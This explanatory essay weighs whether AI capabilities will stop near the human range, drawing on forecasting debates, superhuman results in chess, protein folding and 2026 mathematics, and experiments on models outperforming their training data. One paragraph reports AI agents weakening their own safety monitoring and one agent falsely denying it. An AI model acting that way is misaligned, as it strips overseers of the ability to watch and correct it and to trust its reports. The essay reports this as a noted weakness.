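# Whether AI Capabilities Will Stop Near the Human Range, Even When AI Assists the Research

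## What the claim says and who holds it

The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems expect them to keep improving. Some observers expect this improvement to stop at about the level of capable people. Their full claim is that three things will stay within roughly human levels, even when people use AI to improve AI: the systems' intelligence, meaning how well they reason and learn; their capabilities, meaning the tasks they can carry out; and their affordances, meaning what they can and may do in the world, given their tools, access, money, legal standing and physical reach.

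The last condition, that capabilities will stop near the human range even when AI assists the research, makes the claim much stronger. Anyone who holds it has to explain why humans alone will never build anything better than a human-level system, and also why a large number of human-level AI researchers would fail to.

At least four different predictions go under this description:

- A hard cap is a level that AI cannot pass, whatever the effort.
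- A soft cap is a level past which each further gain costs much more than the gains before it.
- A temporary plateau is a period without progress, which may or may not have a cap behind it.
- Slow growth means that AI, or its effect on the world, keeps increasing at a modest pace and never stops.

Suppose an ordinary adult scores 60 points on a test, the best human alive scores 100, and an AI system has scored 95 three years running. A hard cap at 95 would explain those scores. So would a soft cap, where the next point needs ten times the computing power and nobody wants to pay for it. A late delivery of chips could also explain them, as could growth of a tenth of a point a year on a test that reports only whole points. We can't tell these cases apart from the scores alone, so someone has to run the system with more computing power. The score would stay at 95 under the hard cap, rise to 96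 under the soft cap, and might jump to 110 if late chips were the whole problem. Slow growth is not evidence of a cap, because at a tenth of a point a year the system would still overtake the best human after fifty years.

### Which human, and with which tools

The human range on a task runs from an ordinary adult to the best human alive, and it can be wide. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that no field has a single "human level", because the most skilled person in a village of 100 loses to the most skilled in a city of a million, who loses to the most skilled in the world.

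Researchers at Google DeepMind have set the bar at different levels. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for "Exceptional AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with broad abilities rather than one narrow skill, and an "exceptional" one matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In episode 45 of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan objected that anyone who learns ten words of a small language beats 99% of humanity at it. Samuel Albanie, a co-author of the paper, answered that the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill, so a juggling score would compare the system with people who can already juggle, perhaps with three balls.

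Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set the bar for AGI lower, at the median human on most cognitive tasks. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. By their rough measure, an ASI would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time.

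The thresholds for AGI and ASI are very far apart. A system that stopped at the level of the best living person in every field would easily qualify as AGI but might still fall well short of ASI. Someone who predicts that AI will stop near the human level and someone who predicts that it will go far beyond the typical person could both have that system in mind.

The date is set at 2010 because people can do more as their tools and textbooks improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that humans could in theory match an ASI on any task by building one and giving it the task. The assisted baseline is the performance of humans working with AI tools, so it rises whenever the tools improve. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, use this baseline in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see no useful sense in which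 AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI.

AI can hardly beat that baseline, because a better system makes the people who use it better too. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that in chess, the human on such a team can do little more than defer to the machine. The team and the machine then tie, however strong the machine is. Comparing AI with assisted humans is therefore a good way to test whether people remain useful, but a poor way to test whether AI has stopped improving.

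AI ability is also uneven across tasks, which researchers call "jagged". Chess programs and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, already outperform every human at their narrow tasks, so the claim is false if it covers every task. The remaining dispute is about the broad range of cognitive work, where averages can still mislead. A system that is far above the best human at half its tasks and below an ordinary adult at the other half may have an average inside the human range, even though none of its individual abilities is.

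### How the systems improve

Current models acquire most of their abilities in two steps. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict very large amounts of mostly human-made text and other data. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs or actions that score well and works most easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. A trained model can also do better on a problem by using more computation, known as test-time compute, for instance to reason at greater length or try many answers. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method trains an equally good model with a third of the computation, the same chips provide three times the effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors, 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for better algorithms, to get 11.25,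 which they round down to tenfold a year. This is growth in inputs, and they leave open whether it yields linear growth in ability, exponential growth or something in between.

### Who holds it

In a January 2024 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen (2024, *My new podcast with Dwarkesh Patel*) doubted that, once OpenAI's GPT models reached about version 5.5, one could just "turn up the dial on smarts" and have them unite general relativity with quantum mechanics. He said that some problems may have no answer and that "maybe the universe isn't that legible". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2024, *On Dwarkesh's 3rd Podcast With Tyler Cowen*) took Cowen to mean that AI's intelligence, capabilities and affordances would top out essentially within the human range, even with AI available to help people go further. This is the fullest statement of the claim, but Mowshowitz saw no reason to expect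 such a limit. He did put substantial probability on AI progress stalling for one reason or another.

Cowen's words support a weaker claim. No physicist has united the two theories, so a system that failed to do so could still be better than every physicist. And if the universe is hard to understand, the limit comes from the universe, and there is no particular reason for it to fall at the human level.

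A year later, Cowen defended a different position in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, because human bottlenecks matter more as AI gets more productive. For example, if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the pace of drug approval becomes the constraint. He adds that his guess doesn't rest on pessimism about what the models can do. The slow growth he predicts is more in AI's effects than in its abilities. In *The Three AI Pills*, Mowshowitz describes a related group who expect AI to become significantly more advanced but think the practical value of extra intelligence will reach a limit.

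A reader who replied to Mowshowitz's 2024 post argued for the soft cap, placing it at roughly human ability and reasoning that copying existing skills is much easier than discovering new ones. The reader expected the cap only to delay progress, since large numbers of AI researchers would get past it at some point.

In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport argues for the plateau. He compares pretraining to building a car and the later training to souping it up. In this comparison, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, but he argues that bigger pretraining runs then stopped producing such jumps, and the industry turned to tuning the models it had. His evidence is about the models of 2025. If progress did plateau that year, the plateau was short, because the achievements that Genewein and colleagues list from 2026 include a proof about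 the equations of fluid flow (a finite-time blow-up in the forced Navier–Stokes problem) and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts.

Someone can doubt that AI will advance quickly and still expect it to advance far. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cowen, calls himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). AI companies were paying for special training environments to teach models to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet. Patel thought this made little sense if a system that learns as people do was close, though he expected one eventually. Of all these writers, Cowen in 2024 came closest to claiming a hard cap, and he said only that he was not sure.

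### The opposite assumption at Google DeepMind

Shah and colleagues (April 2025) base DeepMind's safety planning on the assumption that AI will not stop improving at a task once it matches the best human. They call this assumption "no human ceiling" and support it with three claims.

One argument is that AI has already beaten the best humans at several tasks. This rules out any general rule that a machine cannot surpass its makers, but the examples are mostly games and other problems with clear measures of success, so extending the conclusion to law or management needs a further argument. Shah and colleagues offer one, which is that AI is becoming more general. They cite OpenAI's model o1, a single system that reached the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and was more accurate than people with doctorates on a set of graduate-level science problems. From this trend they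 expect superhuman performance to spread to more and more tasks. The inference was loose at the time, since by their own account general systems were still well below human experts on many tasks, but AI's results in mathematics in 2026 have strengthened it.

The remaining claim is that there are no principled arguments for AI progress stopping at the level of the most capable humans. Shah and colleagues report that they looked for such arguments and found none, though they call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal". They add that superhuman systems often work very differently from people, and that AI ability has so far risen with computing power, which can keep growing. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a published dialogue about how soon advanced AI will arrive, says it would be an "odd coincidence" if progress stopped right around human level. The participant calls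 this argument naive, which seems fair, because it works only if nothing keeps AI near the human level, and some things might. Models learn from text that people wrote, people grade much of their output, and on some tasks the best people may already be close to the best possible result.

An unsuccessful search by one company's researchers is weak evidence that all the candidates fail. But the assumption does not need much evidence, for two reasons. First, it is modest enough that a soft cap, where progress gets more expensive but doesn't stop, would not contradict it. Second, it guides planning, and wrongly assuming a ceiling would be worse than wrongly assuming there is none. If progress slows to a crawl, Shah and colleagues expect much of the danger their research addresses to disappear, and much of the research to become irrelevant. If they had assumed a ceiling and progress continued,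 they would be relying on human supervisors to check systems they could no longer follow.

Genewein and colleagues go further and judge it unlikely that AI will plateau at or near human intelligence, at least for collectives and organisations of AI systems. They are less committed about a single model. They argue that digital systems have advantages over people that grow with computing power. Developers can speed a system up, enlarge its working memory, copy it with everything it has learned, and pool the experience of all the copies. If progress does stop, they expect diminishing returns or limits on effective compute to determine the level. They also allow that current methods may reach their natural limits by the end of the decade. Their paper is not an independent check on the 2025 assumption, because Albanie, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both papers.

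### Whether the question makes sense

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the terms of this dispute. They argue that intelligence is not well defined, especially across species, and that nobody can measure it on a one-dimensional scale. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". If they are right, the question of whether AI will stop at the human level has no meaningful answer.

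The AI Futures Project answers with a joke paper. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), dated April 1, gives seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that predicting a "larger" machine has no clear meaning, because largeness might mean height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth times the square of height. Another is that humans are universally large because they can stand on chairs. A third is that no machine could be larger than that same machine and a human together, which is the assisted-baseline argument applied to size. The AI Futures Project adds that a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger or smaller than a person depending on the measure, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. It treats intelligence the same way, arguing that whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein has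 no answer, but that Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

The reply works at the extremes, because the jet exceeds a person on practically every measure anyone would use. It works less well for an AI system near the human range, which is more like the snake. For such a system, the objection is a good reason to doubt that anyone can name the day when AI becomes smarter than people.

This objection has much less force against the question of a ceiling, which does not require a single scale. For each task, we can ask whether AI performance levels off somewhere between an ordinary adult and the best human alive, and then ask on how many tasks that happens. Anyone who wants a single number can turn to the Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as a conceptual reference point. It defines intelligence as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more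 weight on the simpler ones. No one can calculate the score exactly, but it shows that a ranking is possible in principle.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the question task by task. They accept that AI capabilities as a whole are likely to increase indefinitely, but they think that in many areas people already perform close to the best that chance allows. In two such areas, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interest, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit near the human level. It says its biggest disagreement with them, however, is over its expectation that AI will enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think it more likely that AI development will be automated gradually.

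## Where AI already exceeds the best humans

AI took decades to pass the best human players of draughts, chess and Go. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, measured how long programs took to get from beginner level to the top of the human range. Its *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) reports that draughts took more than 33 years, ending in 1994. Chess took about four decades, from the late 1950s, when the first programs could play a full game, to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go took more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

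Image recognition went differently. In the usual test, ImageNet, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person, but only three more to match a trained one.

The fact that AI has stayed within the human range at a task for a long time is therefore poor evidence that it can't exceed that range. By 2010, Go programs had been better than beginners and worse than champions for more than twenty years, and by 2017 they were better than every human player.

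Progress did not stop at the level of the best human in any of the four cases. Draughts programs improved for another 13 years, until they reached perfect play in 2007. The rules of draughts make perfect play the limit, and that limit was above the level of the best human players. Go programs and image classifiers were still improving in 2020, when AI Impacts recorded its last figures.

It is harder to say whether progress slowed near the top, because a count of years doesn't measure how much the programs improved each year. The choice of scale can also make progress appear to slow. The blog post *performance trends in ai* (2017) originally described progress in image recognition as slowing, but retracted this after someone pointed out that accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a program's error rate falls from 16% to 8%, then 4%, then 2%. Its accuracy rises by 8 points, then 4, then 2, which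 looks like a slowdown. But the program halves its errors each time, so the three steps are equal on a logarithmic scale. By that measure, image recognition improved at a roughly steady rate from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

### How far above the best human

Chess players have a scale that does measure distance, the Elo rating. It turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a player rated d points above the opponent, the expected score per game is

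E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The best chess engine of 2024 had a rating of 3643. The highest rating any human has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. Under the Elo formula, that 761-point gap gives the engine an expected score of about 98.8%. Over 100 games, Carlsen at his peak could expect two or three draws and no wins. A good club player rated 2121 would have had about the same chances against him. This is an estimate, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines and people earn theirs against people.

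The formula also shows that chess engines could improve greatly and still seem to have levelled off if they were judged only by their results against people. An engine 400 points stronger than the best of 2024 would score about 91% against it. Against Carlsen, the expected score would rise only from 98.8% for the 2024 engine to 99.9% for the stronger one.

AlphaFold is an example of superhuman performance outside games. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists traditionally find the shape by experiment, which can take months or years, but AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence alone. Researchers test such programs in CASP, a blind competition that uses proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width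 of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021).

Nobody can predict a protein's shape in their head, so AlphaFold competed with specialists using other software. It learned from measured shapes rather than human guesses, so people's ability to guess shapes didn't limit it. AlphaFold has surpassed the best human predictors but not the best human experiments, because laboratory measurement still defines the correct answer.

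### Mathematics and cryptography in 2026

AI's results in mathematics went from mixed to historic within about five months. In June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in the second batch of a test called First Proof (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*).

Progress has been fast on FrontierMath, a larger collection of very difficult math problems whose answers a computer can check. When the research group Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. By September 2026 they solved 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had predicted 32% for the end of that year. In 2025, Epoch AI gave a sample of the problems to eight teams of mathematicians and strong students,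 and the average team solved 19%. The teams had only four and a half hours, so specialists with more time would have done better. But the problems span so many branches of mathematics that it is hard to imagine one person reaching 94%.

These problems all had known answers, so HAWK was a better test of discovery. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that this took 60 hours of work and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, each of which doubles the attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack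 about 18 billion billion times easier. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Their withdrawal is good evidence that the attack is sound, since they had as much reason as anyone to look for a mistake in it.

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or partial results on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). People did little to steer the unreleased model that produced them, since most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. At that rate, all 372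 would take about 1,100 hours, or less than seven weeks of continuous running, not counting failed attempts.

The model failed on many of the problems it attempted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so the 372 with published results are about 9% of the total. Of those 372, 63% (about 234) were fully solved and another 27% were solved only in special cases. Full solutions cover only 6% of the whole set, but nobody had solved these problems before. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

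About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A successful check guarantees the statement written in the code, which may differ from the statement in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, describes a program that seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, so the program's statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Among the 290 OpenAI theorems that have Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

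OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level.

A model with 4,000 problems to choose from can succeed on the ones that happen to suit it and still be weaker than people at the rest. This is a reasonable objection to the October results, but it doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

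### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a comment by the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says one could previously ask whether the famous problems AI was solving were ones that were easier for AI. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

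Few people expected the proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include this one, by the end of 2026. If experts can be so wrong about what AI will do within weeks, their sense that a task is too hard for AI is weak evidence of where any cap on its capabilities lies.

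The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after four checks. Alpöge proved the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts had already examined. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

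*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes independent checks by a mathematician at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems also include a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, his colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version that passed the same kinds of checks in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

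The human contribution to the proof was substantial. In the letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge says he set the direction, which was to combine two quite different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting. He guided the work to a comparable situation in the real problem, and from there, he writes, Claude "began to leave me in awe". His example is a step that chains together constructions called theta lifts. To handle a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand of them.

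We can't tell how much of the result Claude would have reached by itself. It had failed at the problem earlier in 2026. Anthropic says that Claude was asked to resolve the hypothesis and instead produced a different new result about the zeta function. The main reason for the later success might be Alpöge's direction, a better model or newer mathematics. His timeline runs from a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 to the finished proof on November 16.

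Alessandro Maria Masullo has written an attempted proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. It runs to more than 900 pages, though he says it has problems and is far from ready. If it turns out to be right, proving the hypothesis was within the range of the best human alive, and the advantage of Alpöge and Claude was mainly speed. The same doubt applies to any newly solved problem, because people might have been able to solve it even though nobody had. The comparison is much cleaner in chess, where the best human and the machine can play each other.

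This doubt is weaker for the October manuscripts taken together. A very good mathematician might have solved any one of those problems after years of work, but nobody could have solved more than 200 of them, across most areas of mathematics, in a few weeks.

### Where people are still better

The clearest measurement of a remaining weakness comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules and goals players must discover by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every puzzle and that the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's results in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable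 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

So on the standard setup, even the newest models fail some puzzles that people can solve. The gap of almost 30 points between Astra's two scores suggests that much of its shortfall comes from the software around the model. The standard score has also risen quickly, from almost nothing to more than 70% in eight months. Even a perfect score would not put AI above humans, because people can solve every puzzle in the test.

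Other weaknesses are harder to measure. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). Williams raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. This is conjecture, not a test result, but it describes the gap well, since a wedding plan has no correct answer to check against and the couple's wishes may change halfway through.

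Mathematics also has an open-ended part, explaining a proof so that other people can use its ideas, and AI has done much less well at it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, but two days after the release the guide still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Tao had said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Williams writes that the proof is so long, broad and rough that nobody can yet say whether it will provide either. However, two days is a short time, and people also find a proof of this length hard to explain. Claude also helped to produce the much shorter version within the week.

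AI can also misjudge what AI is able to do. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which someone asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It did not consider that the question might be a hint that a proof already existed. The human forecasters were also wrong, but they were much less confident. This is only one forecast, so it is weak evidence of a general weakness.

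A more practical failing is assuming permission. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Most competent employees would have asked first. OpenAI said the behavior could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The report came before Astra's November results, so the newest model may behave differently.

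Of these weaknesses, only the one on ARC-AGI-3 comes from a test that compares the newest models with people on the same tasks. The list also goes out of date quickly. First Proof would have been on it in June, but by November a score of six or seven out of ten on research problems was a poor measure of what the best models could do.

### Tasks with a test and tasks without one

Chess programs are enough to refute the claim that AI is capped near the human level on every task, and the later results refute the weaker claim that AI can surpass people only at games. But all of these successes came on tasks with a reliable test. A chess game has a winner, a laboratory can measure a protein, a computer can check a proof, and cryptographers can determine whether an attack works. These results are therefore consistent with a cap that applies only to open-ended work, such as running a company or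 deciding which research is worth doing.

However, the lack of superhuman results in open-ended work is weak evidence for such a cap. There is no agreed way to test whether a system manages a company better than the best human manager. A system that did might look merely competent for years, particularly if the people judging it were less able than it was. So we should expect the clear cases of superhuman performance to come from checkable tasks, whether or not a cap exists elsewhere.

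Yudkowsky and Williams disagree about how widely this skill will apply. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI. Williams accepts that this is possible but thinks the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. If Yudkowsky is right, a limit on AI's ability at open-ended work might not matter much, because a good deal of AI research has measurable results, such as whether a new training method lowers a model's error.

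The Riemann proof also bears on whether AI will stay within human levels even when it assists the research. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with people who use AI, and by that baseline the proof is a human achievement, because a person working with AI produced it. But the claim is that such a partnership will not get far past what people can do. Mathematicians working without AI had not finished a proof in 167 years, and Claude had failed earlier in the same year. Alpöge and Claude took less than six weeks, starting from a result that another company's AI had produced.

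In number theory, AI assistance has taken research beyond what people had managed without it. It might do the same for AI research, but experiments there are slower to check. A computer can verify a proof in hours, whereas a company has to train a very large model to find out whether a new training method works at full scale.

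## Learning from human data

The language models behind the results in mathematics began by learning to predict human writing. A common argument for a ceiling near the human level starts from that fact:

1. Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts the next word that a person wrote.
2. The best score therefore goes to a model that writes exactly as people do, mistakes included.
3. Copying an ability is much cheaper than discovering it. Many twelve-year-olds can learn calculus, but hardly anyone could have invented it.
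4. AI should therefore improve quickly while there are human abilities left to copy, and much more slowly after that.

This would be a soft cap, because discovery is slow but not impossible.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give a mathematical version. They measure a model by its loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. If C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the lowest loss a developer can reach is roughly

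L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the irreducible error, which remains for any predictor using the available information because people are not fully predictable. With 10²⁰ operations the loss is about 2.55, and with a million times as many it is 1.80. Another hundredfold increase lowers it only to 1.75. Halving the gap between the loss and 1.7 always takes about 87 times more computation.

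The floor limits how well a model can predict text, which is different from limiting how capable it can become. Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. A chemist may spend a year on an experiment and report the result in one sentence. Writing that sentence only requires copying down the result, but to predict it, a model would have to know more chemistry than the chemist did before the experiment. A model very close to the floor could therefore be well above the best human in some respects. However, such sentences are rare, so learning to predict them hardly lowers the loss, and a developer has to use a lot of computation before the model learns to do it. Gundlach and colleagues limit their result to models that learn from a fixed body of human text. They expect reinforcement learning and AI-generated data to change what models learn, and are unsure whether their formula would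 still apply.

### Sutskever's reply

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, rejected the argument in a 2023 interview with Patel. To predict what people write, he said, a model has to learn what produces the writing, including people's thoughts and feelings and the world they describe. A model that has learned this, he argued, can also predict people who don't exist. If asked what someone with far more insight than any living person would do, it could extrapolate an answer from the ordinary people in its data. He thought this would work to a decent degree, though not indefinitely.

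However, a model can predict fairly well without finding what produces its data. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues trained a model on the orbits of many imaginary planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. But it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. A language model trained on physics books might do better, since this model was trained only on orbits.

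The model may also extrapolate the wrong thing. If we ask for the work of an unprecedented genius, we may get text that sounds the way readers expect a genius to sound.

The reader who argued for a soft cap in reply to Mowshowitz's 2024 post also objected that if prediction were enough by itself, companies could train their models on random video and radio recordings. In the reader's view, companies work hard to get human text because people have already observed the world and condensed what they found into language. But people have described only part of the world, and to learn the rest, AI would have to observe it directly, which takes far more data for each thing learned.

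This seems right, but it puts the limit at everything humanity has written down, which is far beyond what any one person knows. Nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of the world's physics, law and medicine. A model that had learned all of it and could combine it would beat the best human at any task that draws on many fields.

### How a model can beat its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained only to imitate can outperform everyone it imitates. They call this transcendence and define it as getting a better average result than the best single expert in the training data.

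Zhang and colleagues used chess, where skill is easy to measure. From about a billion games on the website Lichess, they built training sets that left out every player rated above a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They trained small models, with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They gave the models no board, no rules and no information about which players were good. To rate the models, they had each one play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths. A model that failed five times in a row to produce a legal move lost the game.

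The model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first was therefore about 500 points above the best players it learned from, and with an expected score of about 95%, it would have beaten them almost every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the best of them.

The two successes depended on how the models chose their moves. A model gives every possible move a probability, and a setting called temperature, written τ, determines how it uses them. It plays move i with probability

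pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the good move, while 30% make one blunder and 30% another. At temperature 1, the model copies these proportions and plays the good move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it plays the good move 47% of the time, and at 0.1 about 90%. At temperatures close to zero, it always plays the most popular move. The successful models used a temperature of 0.001, so they in effect chose each move by a vote among the players whose games they learned from.

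Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model at temperature 1 can't outperform its best teacher. It behaves like a randomly chosen teacher, so its average result is the average of the teachers' results, which can't be higher than the best teacher's. The proof assumes that every teacher is equally likely to have supplied the example for any given situation.

Voting helped most in a small number of positions. Across 100 games, it raised the 1000-limit model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake. Different players make different mistakes, so voting filters them out.

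A simpler case shows how powerful this is. Suppose independent judges answer yes-or-no questions and the majority decides. If each judge is right with probability p, a majority of n judges (n odd) is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n.

| Number of judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
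|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The last column shows that when most people share a misconception about a question, adding judges makes the answer worse. Imitation can therefore remove people's independent mistakes, but it keeps the mistakes they share and may even strengthen them.

This probably explains why the third chess model failed. Zhang and colleagues found that the games of players rated up to 1500 contained less variety than those of the weaker groups. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Players stay at 1500 mostly because they lack knowledge that others at that level also lack.

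In this experiment, imitation produced a ceiling at the level of ordinary club players. The ceiling depended on which games the models learned from, not on the limits of human ability. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

### Combining what different people know

Removing errors is only one way a model can outperform the people whose data it learns from. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They tested each by training language models on texts by simulated experts about invented people and places, so none of the facts could have been in the models' earlier training.

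The first is denoising, which is the voting described above. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the others, but a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The right answer got the most votes because the wrong answers were spread over many different names. In a yes-or-no vote, the majority would usually be wrong if each expert were right only 20% of the time.

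Selection means learning from whoever knows the subject. With enough experts to learn from, a model became almost perfect even when each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts. This worked because the experts wrote mainly about what they knew. If people comment just as often on subjects they don't understand, and share the same misconceptions, a model has no way to pick out those who know the subject.

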